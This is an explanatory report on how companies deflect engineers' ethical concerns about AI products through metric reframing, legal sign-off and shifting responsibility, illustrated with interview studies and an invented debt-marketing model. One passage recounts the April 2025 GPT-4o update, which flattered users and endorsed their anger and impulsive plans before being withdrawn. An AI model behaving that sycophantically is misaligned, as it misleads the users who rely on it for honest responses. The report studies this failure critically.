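# How companies respond to engineers' ethical concerns about AI systems: technical reframing, deferral to compliance and modular disclaimers

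## What engineers object to, and the ways a company can answer

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) products sometimes tell their employer that a product, one of its features or a particular use of it may wrong or harm someone. Such an objection is called an *ethical concern* here, whatever its merits. The person who raises one usually wants to know whether the company should build the product at all, or sell it to a particular buyer. In many reported cases, the company asks for a measurement, sends the matter to legal review, or says that another team or the customer is responsible, without answering that question.

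These three responses have no settled names, so this report calls them *technical reframing*, *deferral to compliance* and *modular disclaimer*. The grouping combines findings from separate research on fairness metrics, on legal and policy review, and on the division of labour in software. Companies do not sort their own replies this way, and a single reply can fall under more than one label.

### Who raises concerns and who hears them

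Data scientists, designers, testers and the people who label training data raise objections, as well as engineers. Olson, Fischer and colleagues surveyed 217 software practitioners in many roles and countries through a paid online panel for *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025). Of the 181 who answered the question, 68 (38%) said that their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. The survey covered all kinds of software, not just AI. Some concerns may never reach anyone with authority. Among respondents who saw ethical issues in their employer's software, 23 of 122 rarely or never gave their view to more senior colleagues.

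Workers also object collectively. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), a study of labour organisers in the technology industry, found that most campaigns put pay and job security first, but that many organisers could not separate those demands from worries about policing, war and the climate. One data worker described feeling powerless after realising that the data they had labelled might have been used to train AI weapons.

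A concern often goes first to a product manager, who sets a product's priorities and timetable. Engineers and designers tend to see product managers as gatekeepers, people who can stop a product. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product roles for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, which had funding from Google. The managers instead described themselves as "guardrails" who uphold the standards senior management sets and leave ethical decisions to senior management, so the person who hears an objection may not think it is theirs to decide.

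Larger companies may also have a responsible-AI team, whose job is to find and reduce harms from the company's AI systems. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, found that such roles have become more common since about 2023, along with steering committees and oversight boards. The same literature describes the teams as severely understaffed and reports that leaders often push back when a remedy would cost money or delay a launch. Legal and compliance departments also hear concerns, usually secondhand. When a firm builds software for a client, the client may take part in the discussion and make the final decision.

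### What engineers report objecting to

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) follows engineers' concerns further than the other studies do, from first doubt to resignation, though it is not specifically about AI. The researchers asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were supposed to work on. They deliberately left "ethical" undefined because they thought starting from a set principle such as fairness would exclude wider objections. The survey ran for 87 days between May and August 2022 and drew 115 responses, and 21 of the respondents then gave interviews averaging about 40 minutes. The researchers recruited through Twitter, engineering message boards, the Stack Overflow blog and a developer meetup.

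The respondents had been coding for 17 years on average. Most lived in North America (68) or Europe (34), and 80 were men. Only one interviewee worked for one of the largest technology companies at the time, whereas many other studies focus on ethics staff at such firms. Most interviewees were building "smart" systems, whether or not they called them AI. All of them had volunteered, so the counts describe these objectors and can't be used to estimate rates among engineers in general.

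Military uses came up most often, in 17 responses, and the system that respondents named most was navigation software for autonomous drones. Privacy came up in 14 responses. One company, for instance, collected customers' locations although its product had no use for them. Thirteen respondents objected to advertising work such as getting around spam filters or falsely telling shoppers that stock was nearly gone. Eleven objected to surveillance of employees or citizens. Environmental damage came up in four responses, and job losses and inequality in three each. Of all these concerns, inequality is the closest to the fairness tests that responsible-AI teams run.

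Widder and colleagues also sorted the concerns by *scope*, meaning how much of the company's plans a concern calls into question. They distinguish concerns about a bug, an intended feature, a whole product, and the business itself, and note that these levels overlap.

An engineer who worked on simulations of construction cranes noticed a safety problem and reported it. Several crane accidents had been widely reported, everyone was nervous, and the company welcomed his report. It investigated and traced the fault to a data entry error. The same engineer also told the interviewers about an insurance project where the instruction was to round down the GPS coordinates of properties under assessment, which would have denied some owners certain kinds of cover. The engineer, who had lived through a flood, proposed that the software return a third result besides yes and no, for properties on the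 boundary that needed a further check. The client cut him off and told him to get on with it. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him, and he quit.

In the remaining case, a manager wanted a workplace compliance app to show where workers were at all times, though most of them had installed it on their own phones. The developer suggested switching the tracking off whenever a phone left the work site. His manager agreed that the company could not monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the fix as too much work.

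The crane and insurance cases involve the same engineer, so the difference in outcome is hard to attribute to his persuasiveness. Correcting the crane simulation gave the company what it already wanted, a working product. In the insurance case, the client had asked for the rounding, so objecting to it meant questioning the client. In the tracking case, the manager conceded the ethical point but would not pay for the remedy. A few anecdotes from different workplaces cannot separate the effect of a concern's scope from that of a particular client's temperament, and a narrow scope does not guarantee that a company will act. A virtual reality developer proposed options for skin colour and one-handed use, both of which a well-known competitor already offered, and was told that nobody had asked for them.

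Changing the code doesn't help when an engineer objects to something broader than a feature. An engineer at a payday lender didn't object to his own task, preventing fraud, but he did object to payday lending. He said that raising this would mean asking the founders to shut down the business, and he didn't consider it a concern one can raise.

Some engineers proposed technical fixes, as above, and some put the concern in terms the company already cared about. A machine-learning researcher worried that a face identification system, which works out who a person is, would end up being used for surveillance. He persuaded management to build face verification instead, which checks whether two pictures show the same person. He had mentioned bias and surveillance, but he mainly argued that the team was too small for face identification, the harder project. He got the outcome he wanted, and the company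 never had to decide whether face identification was acceptable.

Others refused by doing the work badly on purpose, asking for another project, or giving an ultimatum. One told a manager he would rather be fired than rush out an update to hospital software, and management reconsidered whether it needed the update. Resignation was usually the last resort, and its results were mixed. After one resignation the company hired a replacement, and after another the client cancelled the project. Many avoided the problem by turning down jobs. One interviewee planned to collect documents and take them to the FBI but did not go through with it. Several described anxiety or depression. People with dependants, little savings or a visa tied to their employer were less free to refuse, resign, turn down work or report a company.

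### What a company can say back

A *direct answer* decides the question raised, either by changing the product or by rejecting the concern with reasons. The crane investigation is one example. Some direct answers come before anyone has written code. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) studied practitioners who choose which AI ideas a company should pursue, and found that they turned some down primarily because of the ethical implications. A manager who says "we have thought about this, we disagree, and here is why" has also given a direct answer, even if it doesn't please the engineer.

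A company can also refuse without engaging with the objection, as the insurance client did, or delay by promising to look into it after the launch. It can also retaliate, as with the threat of dismissal in the insurance case. Widder and colleagues report another case, in which a contractor on a job-matching tool for the aid sector objected to poor vetting of employers. A director told the contractor that the sector was small and that their career in it was pretty much over.

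*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list of responses, drawn from 43 public disputes. Institutions denied responsibility, denied or played down the harm, restricted people's means of objecting, justified the algorithm, avoided scrutiny, and made small concessions or played for time. Denying responsibility resembles the modular disclaimer. But employees and professional bodies are only one of four groups of objectors in those disputes, and an institution under attack in the press risks different things than a manager does in a meeting.

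The patterns are easiest to tell apart when applied to the same concern. One contractor in the 2023 interviews worked for a marketing consultancy whose client profited from high-interest loans. The task was to build a customer segmentation model, which sorts customers into groups for marketing, that would find people likely to "take on unsustainable amounts of debt". The contractor thought building it was wrong. The concern was about the whole product, and as Widder and colleagues observe, no change to the implementation would resolve it. The contractor eventually left, and doubted that the firm could deploy the model on its own. All the replies to the contractor that follow are invented for illustration.

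**Technical reframing** replaces the question raised with a measurement or engineering task whose result cannot settle it. The company might answer, *"Good point. Check that the model is equally accurate for men and women and across ethnic groups, and close any gap you find."* This test may expose a real fault, but a model that passes it still finds people heading into ruinous debt, equally well in every group. The test does not settle whether anyone should be looking for them. Whether a measurement reframes a concern depends on what the concern was. If the contractor had complained that the model misjudged women, the same test would have been a sensible first step towards a direct answer.

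In **deferral to compliance**, a manager treats legal or policy approval as settling whether a project is right. *"Legal has signed this off. The lender has its licence, the adverts carry the warnings, and the customers agreed to our using their data."* All of that could be true, but the contractor had not said that the project was illegal. Companies need legal review, and sometimes it does resolve the ethical concern. If the law requires a lender to check that borrowers can repay, a reviewer who stops the campaign on that ground has dealt with the concern.

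**A modular disclaimer** declines a concern because it belongs to another team, supplier or customer, without making sure that anyone there takes it up. A manager at the consultancy might say, *"We only build the segments. Who gets a loan is the lender's decision."* The lender does decide that, and the consultancy may know little about credit. A *handoff* passes a concern from one person, team or firm to another, and a proper one makes sure that someone accepts it. Here, the manager would write to the lender's credit-risk staff, find someone who accepts the question and report back.

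The consultancy could instead have answered directly by declining the contract, or by using the model to keep such customers out of the campaign. It could also have argued that these people would borrow anyway, from worse lenders, and that the client's loans left them better off. The contractor might find that argument weak, but it would still be an answer because it addresses what the contractor objected to and can be disputed.

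None of the definitions requires bad faith. A manager can ask for the fairness test sincerely believing that it deals with the problem. The patterns can also occur together. Suppose the manager says that the responsible-AI team will run the fairness test that company policy requires, and that the project goes ahead if it passes. This response relies on a measurement that cannot settle the matter, substitutes a policy check for a judgement, and hands the concern to another team.

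Something like this mixture occurs in real teams. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) had 16 people from three company teams and one activist group play a card game about what could go wrong with AI systems, then interviewed nearly all of them about how such discussions usually go at work. Company participants said that concerns fell "out of scope", that discussion jumped to technical solutions, and that harms nobody could measure were harder to act on. One participant thought ethics was not his job because a specialist committee handled it. Another described internal ethics tools with a fixed list of questions for the builder, such as whether the system used protected demographic information, that mostly left out wider effects on society. Such tools provide a review procedure but also narrow what gets reviewed.

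### The three patterns in one set of interviews

All three patterns appear in *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026), a November preprint based on interviews with a small sample of 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems used against human trafficking. The systems range from tools that search online data for signs of exploitation to chatbots that advise people who may be victims. The field is useful to study because everyone in it wants to stop trafficking, so indifference is unlikely to explain why a concern goes unaddressed.

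One interviewee, E, develops investigative tools in the private sector and draws on the dark web, advertising data and closed sources. E's procedure for responsible AI is "label it, audit it, validate it", with spot checks for bias and audits of where the data came from. Do-Ngoc and Carmel regard these as meaningful safeguards that nonetheless narrow the concern to whether the output is reliable. This is technical reframing, or close to it, because it leaves out the question of whether anyone should collect these data or classify people by them.

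On privacy, E claimed to care only about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and only insofar as it meant protecting the data E already held. Like deferral to compliance, this reduces a moral question to lawful data handling. But E went on to argue that there is no right to privacy where people are being exploited, and elsewhere defended large-scale data collection by citing the seriousness of child trafficking. However harsh, this reasoning rejects the privacy objection directly, so E's position is only partly deferral.

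L, a software engineer who has built tools for collecting and analysing online data, gives the clearest example of the modular disclaimer. L held that a creator never knows how others will apply a technology, so the duty to question its ethics always falls on the "applicator". E similarly said that after several layers of validation, the rest was up to the courts. E's remark is both a modular disclaimer, because it passes the question to another institution, and a deferral to compliance, because it treats a legal verdict as final. Do-Ngoc and Carmel point out a problem with both positions, which is that early choices shape what anyone downstream can know. For example, a court or an investigator sees the score but may never learn what the developer left out of it.

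The study is limited as evidence about companies because E and L were explaining their own reasoning to a researcher. Nobody had objected to their work, and neither was replying to an employee on a company's behalf. The interviews show that people who build such systems reason this way, so it is plausible that they would answer a colleague similarly, but no interview records anyone doing so. The sample is also small and mixes people from firms with academics, charities and people from law enforcement. The researchers found most interviewees through professional contacts or referrals and did not watch anyone at work. Unlike the classification used here, theirs is based on when a concern gets lost: people may fail to notice it, judge it not important enough, lack the means to act on it or pass it to someone else, or build it into the system only in part.

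Several interviewees built their concerns into the design. N's organisation runs a chatbot for people who may be in danger, and designed it on the assumption that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. It has no accounts, collects no internet addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a quick-exit button. B's team was building a screening tool for workers and considered adding photographs to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff were in favour, but the team decided that the photographs were too risky for the workers and left them out. K, an academic who builds tools for police and border agencies, judged that identifying individuals put a system in a different category of risk from linking data. K stopped short of identification and accepted that this would make the tools less powerful for investigations. But a model of K's that gave more weight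 to people's need for protection had few users.

G's case shows that a thoroughly technical response can meet an ethical concern rather than merely reframe it. G worked with records of trafficking victims at an international organisation, where the concern was that someone could identify the victims from published data. The organisation does not share these records with law enforcement. For research, G used synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones, and differential privacy, which adds calculated noise so that a release reveals very little about any one person. G admitted that someone might reverse the protection in future, but put off dealing with that problem until it arose.

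N, B, G and K worked for a non-profit, a research institute, an international organisation and a university, while E and L both came from the technology industry. With 14 interviewees, that difference could be chance. But B said the team was able to do fieldwork and change direction because a research institute gave it the "luxury of time".

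## Turning a concern into a measurement task

G's synthetic data dealt with the concern because engineers can change how easily a reader could identify someone in published records. Technical reframing can be hard to recognise while it is happening because it uses the same kinds of tests and fixes and often involves the same people.

The contractor's objection to building the marketing consultancy's debt model could become a measurement task in five steps. First, someone restates it as a property of the model, so that "should we be looking for these people?" becomes "is the model biased?" The team then chooses a *proxy metric*, a number that stands for something nobody measures directly. For example, the ratio between two groups' selection rates might stand for fairness. Next, the team sets a threshold for the ratio. Engineers adjust the model until it meets the threshold, and a manager then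 closes the matter.

This sequence is a reconstruction from studies that each document one or two steps. None followed a single objection from start to finish.

The last four steps can all be done carefully and honestly, but the question has changed before they begin. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) suggests why this happens so easily: many things people want from important decisions, including justice, have no natural formulation within a purely predictive framework. A team that looks for a property of the model will find accuracy, error rates and selection rates, but whether anyone should sell these loans is not a property of the model.

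One way to tell reframing from a real answer is to ask whether any result of the measurement could have stopped or changed what the engineer objected to. The crane investigation did so by showing that the simulation was wrong. A fairness test of the debt model could not, because a terrible score could at most delay the launch until the engineers improved it.

Even a relevant measurement can fail this test. If the consultancy counted how many of the selected customers defaulted, but had already decided to deliver the model whatever the count, the result would not affect the decision. So the best time to apply the test is before anyone runs the measurement, when a manager can still write down what the company will do if the result is bad. Afterwards it is hard to know whether a bad result would have mattered, because a company with a good result can always claim that it would have acted on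 a bad one.

### The debt model in numbers

Suppose the model scores 10,000 people in each of two groups and selects 2,400 from group A and 1,600 from group B for the loan campaign. The selection rates are 24% and 16%, and dividing the second by the first gives 0.67.

A common threshold for this ratio is 0.8, which comes from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law. If an employer hires one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, federal agencies generally regard that as evidence of adverse impact. The consultancy would be applying this hiring rule to loan marketing. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that even in employment the rule is not the same as disparate impact, the legal concept that covers neutral-looking practices with discriminatory effects. They also point out that popular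 fairness toolkits, software packages that calculate such metrics, have the rule built in, so engineers can come across it in projects unrelated to hiring.

The consultancy's engineers now adjust the model until it selects 2,000 people from each group, which gives a perfect ratio of 1.0. Assume that 45% of the people selected take a loan and default on it, both before and after the adjustment.

| | Before | After |
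|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 2,400 | 2,000 |
| Selected from group B | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| Defaults in group A | 1,080 | 900 |
| Defaults in group B | 720 | 900 |
| Total defaults | 1,800 | 1,800 |

The campaign harms 1,800 people with or without the adjustment, which only moves 180 of the defaults from group A to group B. The four-fifths rule assumes that selection is good for the person selected, as it is in hiring, but here selection is bad. The original ratio made group B look disadvantaged when the campaign was sparing more of its members.

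Holding the default rate at 45% is a simplification, because a real adjustment would change who gets selected and would probably shift the rate a little. But nothing in the fairness test requires the rate to fall.

A different measurement would be relevant to the objection. Suppose the consultancy agreed in advance to drop everyone whose predicted chance of default was above 10%. If the predictions were accurate, a campaign of 4,000 people should then produce no more than 400 defaults. The contractor might still object, because a default rate doesn't count people who repay by skipping meals or borrowing elsewhere. The client might refuse the condition, but the consultancy would then at least know what it was being asked to do and would have to decide whether to do it.

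### Choosing a number the model already passes

The consultancy might not have needed to adjust anything to pass a test of equal accuracy. The same model could sort 85% of people correctly in each group and still fail the four-fifths rule by selecting 24% of group A and 16% of the other group, if a larger share of group A were heading into that kind of debt.

Such conflicts are common, and better engineering does not always remove them. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In the COMPAS data, recorded reoffending rates differ between Black and white defendants, so a "high risk" label that is equally reliable for both groups cannot also have equal error rates. Someone has to choose which kind of equality matters, but according to Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), official guidance mostly does not explain which form of fairness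 should prevail when two conflict.

In practice, people often assess fairness with metrics that weren't designed to measure it. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners across 23 countries. Eleven used ordinary performance metrics such as accuracy as a proxy for fairness, only three used metrics designed to measure fairness, and twelve did little or no fairness evaluation. One practitioner said of a covid-19 dataset that "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair".

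Judging a model's fairness by its overall accuracy is a mistake even by the standards of fairness testing. A model that is right 95% of the time for 9,000 people and 50% of the time for another 1,000 has an overall accuracy of 90.5%. It would comfortably pass a test of overall accuracy while doing no better than a coin toss for the smaller group.

Some interviewees also described how a concern becomes a requirement. For one, fairness came to mean that a model should predict traffic levels consistently on all types of road. This is a sensible requirement for a traffic model, but it no longer mentions people. Another tested a chatbot by giving it the same query in Christian and Muslim versions, and called it fair when the results matched. This participant also rephrased queries many times and kept the wordings that made the chatbot react least to attributes such as religion. Putting those wordings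 into the product would have been a fix, but if they went into the test, the team was selecting questions the chatbot was likely to pass. It is unclear from the interview which happened.

This evidence comes from 26 people's accounts of their own routines, and many of them were researchers. Boufaied and colleagues document how the middle steps work and how low the standards can be, but they did not ask how a company replies when an engineer objects.

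*Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to observing practitioners turn a concern into a measurement task. In its experiment, 30 machine-learning practitioners worked through building a model for a hospital that wanted to predict which patients would be readmitted. The ten with no experience of fairness methods then had a tutorial on a toolkit and did a second task, for an insurer that wanted to predict how much medical care people would use, partly to set its prices. Twelve of the 30 took the toolkits at face value, running the metrics without considering what they meant and declaring a model satisfactory once certain values, often of arbitrarily picked metrics, came out right. Six of the ten newcomers did this, compared with two of the eleven most experienced participants. Just over half of the more experienced participants volunteered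 worries about the toolkits.

In their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues describe this result more harshly, as practitioners attempting to "falsely justify a model's fairness" with metrics they had chosen. They add that a growing number of recent studies report similar misuse and attribute it to limited technical understanding. Balayn is an author of both papers, so the review doesn't independently confirm the experiment. "Falsely justify" also implies intent, which the experiment could not establish because the volunteers had no employer to please or product to defend. Carelessness or misplaced trust in the software is enough to explain their behaviour. In a company with a launch date, the same habits would produce a reassuring number even if nobody meant to mislead.

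Deng and colleagues find that the tools concentrate on a model's outputs and neglect earlier stages, including problem formulation, when a team decides what the model is for. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), an analysis of 27 AI ethics toolkits, found a lack of guidance on dealing with power inside organisations. An engineer who objects to a product and is given a toolkit therefore gets help calculating a ratio, but no help telling a director that the product shouldn't exist.

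### When the concern has no number

A demand for measurement can also defeat a concern before anyone measures anything. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) draws on 75 interviews, held between early 2021 and late 2023, with people who build AI and other technology. Some of the material overlaps with the 2023 study of engineers' concerns. Widder argues that ethics work has low status in technical culture, and that people try to raise its status by making it look like engineering.

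One AI engineer disliked filling in model cards, which are standard summaries of what a model is for, how well it works and where it may fail. He complained that too much of it was "subjective", because a colleague with the same card, data and model might answer differently. His team was building software to run the model and calculate the entries instead, but he had not worked out whether the questions needed a person to answer them.

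Nobody should have to guess a model's error rate for older women when a program can compute it, and two people who compute it should get the same figure. But a model card may also include a question about which uses are unacceptable. If two colleagues disagree about that, their disagreement is useful because it shows that somebody has a decision to make. Software that answers the question with a number removes the disagreement without anyone having made the decision.

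Another interviewee belonged to a community that makes high-quality deepfakes, synthetic videos that put a person's face on someone else's body. He wanted an "objective" debate about their benefits and disadvantages. He accepted that about 90% of deepfakes were pornography, but said "no one really knows" how many users were making it. He also thought most of it was technically poor. The missing statistic became a reason to set aside the main harm, although a woman who finds herself in such a video is harmed however many others there are. He was speaking for himself and not for a company, but a manager could easily make the same argument.

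This paper gives a fuller account of the virtual reality developer who was told that nobody had asked for more skin colours. She was the only woman of colour on her team. She first cited papers on how diversity brings users back to an application. When that failed, she described her experience of working on a device that showed her white hands. She worried that colleagues would dismiss this as a personal quirk, and didn't want to "rock the boat too much". Widder observes that "nobody" meant no paying user, which excluded the developer making the request.

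The company made the hands grey. This was a neat engineering solution because it treated every user identically and needed no settings menu. It also removed the white hands, which addressed part of her objection. But she had asked for people to be able to see hands like their own, and now nobody could. She disliked the result and called it "colorblind".

The best-known precedent for demanding numbers from worried engineers is the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. On the evening of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch in the cold because they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would fail. In a teleconference that evening, NASA asked one of them, Roger Boisjoly, several times to quantify his concerns. He replied that he couldn't, because he had only the data he had already presented.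 The next morning another of the engineers, Bob Ebeling, predicted a "catastrophic event", as his daughter recalled in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*. The shuttle broke apart shortly after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident largely treated the launch decision as a failure of communication. It thought the launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), put more emphasis on the culture at NASA and its contractors, where people expected quantitative proof and gave engineers' intuition little weight without it. The engineers largely shared these standards, which made it harder for them to press their concerns.

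The *Challenger* engineers' concern was technical from the start, and tests can settle how an O-ring behaves at a given temperature, so this is not quite a case of technical reframing. It is still relevant to AI because the engineers had to prove the danger, and the launch went ahead when they could not quantify it. An engineer who objects to a whole product can be in a worse position, because the company may demand a number when no number would answer the objection.

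OpenAI has described a case in which it gave favourable test results more weight than expert testers' judgement. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered users and went along with their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had reported before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off, but the automated evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company considered holding the update back based on the testers' reports alone, but decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

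No evaluation before the launch specifically tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A bad result in the user trial could have stopped the launch, but user approval is a poor check on sycophancy. People often like flattery, so the fault itself was likely to produce a good result. The testers had not named the problem either. Some were mainly worried about tone and style, so their concern was closer to a hunch than to an ethical objection, and OpenAI did weigh it before overruling it.

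### What measurement does well

Managers who ask for numbers often have good reasons. An engineer's hunch that a model misjudges women can be wrong. Managers who hear many concerns also have to rank them, and the most eloquently argued concern isn't always the most serious.

Some harms are also nearly invisible until someone counts them. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the standard example. They tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, using pictures of members of parliament from African and European countries. The systems misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Bad lighting could plausibly explain one woman's complaint about such a system, but not a gap that size measured on the same set of photographs. A follow-up audit in 2019 found that all three companies had reduced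 their errors, most of all for darker-skinned women. Even Widder, whose paper mainly criticizes the authority of numbers, calls this kind of documentation crucial and notes that testimony to the US Congress has cited the study.

The figures are old and of little use for judging today's systems. But the measurement was a real answer to the complaint, because it confirmed that the systems failed for certain people, as the complaint said, and the companies could fix the problem.

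Many smaller concerns also call for measurement. One person Boufaied and colleagues interviewed had worked with a face recognition model that kept making mistakes about Black people in Ecuador, where its American training data was a poor match. Somebody worried about those mistakes should want an error rate for each group, and then better data. Asking whether face recognition should exist would be a distraction, unless that was the worry.

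Measurement also draws in people who would otherwise not think about fairness. In the toolkit experiment, the newcomers rarely considered it during the first task. After the tutorial, they began to discuss who the model's outputs might be unfair to and how much accuracy they would give up to correct that. One experienced participant used the toolkit's results to explain the problem to business colleagues who couldn't code.

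Critics fear that toolkits make people forget wider harms. Balayn and colleagues looked for this effect and found no evidence that the toolkits increased or decreased how much participants thought about harms beyond unfair outcomes. This is some evidence against Widder's argument that AI ethics gains legitimacy from numbers only to the extent that they displace lived experience. People in Widder's interviews trusted numbers and discounted experience, but the interviews can't show that the first causes the second, let alone in equal measure. The sessions in Balayn's experiment, however, lasted only an hour or two, and a habit of equating ethics with fairness scores would presumably take longer to form. Conversation did widen some newcomers' view, and one credited the interviewer's questions more than the toolkit.

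Companies rarely have time for an ideal evaluation. For *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025) interviewed 21 fairness specialists from universities and industry about how business constraints shape their tests. In a dissertation the same year, Smith (2025) argued that an evaluation can be imperfect but satisfactory and still succeed. That seems right for bugs and for many features, where a rough check will find more faults than no check. It doesn't help with the debt model, because a company would learn no more about the loans from a perfect measurement of the gap between groups A and B than from a crude one.

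Fairness testing has also become more routine. Deng and colleagues report that studies published since 2023 more often describe established procedures, and that some teams now look for bias while still deciding what problem to solve. Companies should therefore catch more faults before launch, but managers who face a broader objection also have a ready-made test to offer in reply. It is unknown which effect is larger.

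### When the metric covers half of the concern

Engineers' objections often combine different concerns. Imagine an engineer at a face recognition company who objects to selling its system to a city's police. The engineer says that the system is wrong more often about dark-skinned women, so the police will arrest innocent people, and that it would let the police identify everyone at a protest. The company measures error rates by skin colour and gender and finds a large gap. It postpones the sale for six months, closes the gap, and then sells the system, which can still be used to identify protesters.

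The measurement delayed the sale and improved the system, so it would be unfair to call it evasion. The company gave a nearly direct answer to the first reason but none to the second. The repair may even have made things worse on that point, because a system that recognises everyone equally well is better at picking out protesters. The manager reframes the second reason as the first if he or she closes the whole matter because the error rates are now equal. The company could have dealt with the second reason separately, by writing a ban on use at protests into the contract or by explaining why the police should have this power.

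Even the first reason is only partly about error rates. Suppose the old system produced one false match in every 1,000 searches and the police ran 10,000 searches a year, resulting in ten false matches. The improved system produces one in every 5,000, but because it works so well, the police now run 100,000 searches a year and get twenty false matches. Twice as many people are at risk of a wrongful arrest, even though the error rate has fallen by 80%. These figures are also invented, and more careful police work could prevent some of those arrests. Still, the company would need to know how the police planned to use the system before it could claim to have dealt with false arrests.

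The engineer may have contributed to the confusion. People who want to be heard tend to lead with whatever the company takes seriously, as the virtual reality developer did with her papers on user retention. A manager who hears mostly about error rates could sincerely believe that they are the concern. The manager could clear this up by asking whether the engineer would still object if the error rates were equal. An engineer who says no is asking for a measurement and should get one. If the answer is yes, the company will still have to decide how to respond to the objection after the test.

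### Humble technical practices

Widder proposes *humble technical practices*, meaning quantified or technical work that aims to make clear the limits of what people can learn from it. Researchers already list technical flaws at the end of their papers, but Widder wants them to go beyond this by pointing out what numbers in general leave out and directing readers to people who know about the problem in other ways, above all those the technology has harmed. Widder also favours audits led by activists and advocates over audits that companies run privately.

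For the debt model, a fairness report that states its limits might read: "Selection rates are now equal. This does not show whether the campaign should target these people. Debt advisers and former borrowers could tell you what happens to the people it targets." Adding the last two sentences takes almost no effort. They would make it harder for a manager to treat the concern as settled because the rates are equal, since the same report states that the question is still open.

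But a manager could agree with the whole report and still launch the campaign. Acknowledging the limits of numbers helps when a company has mistaken a measurement for an answer, but it helps less when the company already has the missing knowledge and doesn't act on it. For example, the virtual reality developer had told her team what it was like to use the product, and the contractor knew what the loans did to people. Caveats can also become routine, and a company that automates its model cards could automate the caveats too.

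Some teams do act on experience without waiting for a metric. Widder interviewed a developer of a body-scanning health app whose team tried the scanner on themselves. They recognised that seeing a scan could worsen some people's problems with body image, so they designed a tutorial to prepare users for it. The concern was about a feature, so the team could address it without asking whether the company should scan bodies. The developer said that caring about customers motivated the work.

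After the failed update, OpenAI committed to blocking launches on the basis of proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when user trials look good. If it keeps that promise, a tester's judgement can stop a release, which no caveat can do. The commitment covers how a model behaves, including deception, reliability and personality, but not whether the company should build a given product or sell it to a given customer. To deal with the contractor's objection, the consultancy would have to name someone with the authority to refuse the campaign and require that person to give reasons for going ahead.

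## Sending a concern to legal and compliance review

Many companies employ lawyers, privacy specialists and compliance staff who can delay a project. A manager who does not know how to handle an engineer's objection can send it to them, which is often sensible. This becomes deferral to compliance when the manager treats their approval as proof that the project is ethically right.

### What a reviewer does with a concern

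Companies organise these reviews differently, but the steps are usually similar. The reviewer first sorts the project into categories the rules recognise, such as "uses personal data" or "makes hiring decisions". The reviewer then checks the project against each category's requirements and approves it, approves it with conditions, or blocks it.

The GDPR requires one such review before a company uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The company must describe what it plans to do and why, judge whether the plan is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to those people, and list the measures it will take to address those risks. If it cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before using the data.

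Suppose the contractor's objection to the debt model goes to a reviewer who uses a simpler form, with fields for the source of the data, the legal ground for using them, protected characteristics such as ethnicity, and the client's licences. All the entries are satisfactory. Nobody dismisses the contractor's question, "Is it right to look for people heading into ruinous debt?", but the form has no field for it, so the reviewer instead considers "May we use these data for marketing?"

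In this example, the question changes during the sorting, before any lawyer gives an opinion, so even careful legal work afterwards won't address the original question.

When a concern fits no category, a reviewer can record that there is no issue, file it under the nearest heading, or return it to the manager as a "business decision". If it is filed under reputational risk, for example, people discuss what newspapers would write about the campaign instead of what the loans do to borrowers. "Business decision" is the most accurate label, because the law leaves the choice to the company, but it only helps if someone then makes the decision. A manager in a hurry may hear only that legal had no objection. Lawyers can make this misunderstanding less likely by adding a line to the approval: "We found nothing unlawful. We have not considered whether the company should do this."

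### Reviews that answer the concern

Legal review is the best place to send some concerns. A privacy lawyer might have helped the developer whose manager rejected a fix for the worker-tracking app as too much work. In Europe, an employer that tracked people home through their own phones would struggle to show that the tracking was necessary, so the fix would have been required. Legal advice can address a concern like this because the law restricts nearly the same thing the developer objected to.

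Broader concerns need a reviewer who is authorized to consider them. Deng and colleagues describe proposals for algorithm review boards, modelled on the committees that approve research on human subjects, but report that these boards are rare and often lack clear authority.

To give the contractor's objection a fair chance, a company would need reviewers who are allowed to consider it and who can either stop the campaign or make someone senior overrule them in writing. A legal department that can block anything unlawful still judges products only on legal grounds. An ethics board without a veto may be able to consider a wider range of concerns, but the manager can ignore its advice.

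### Practitioners who ask about the law first

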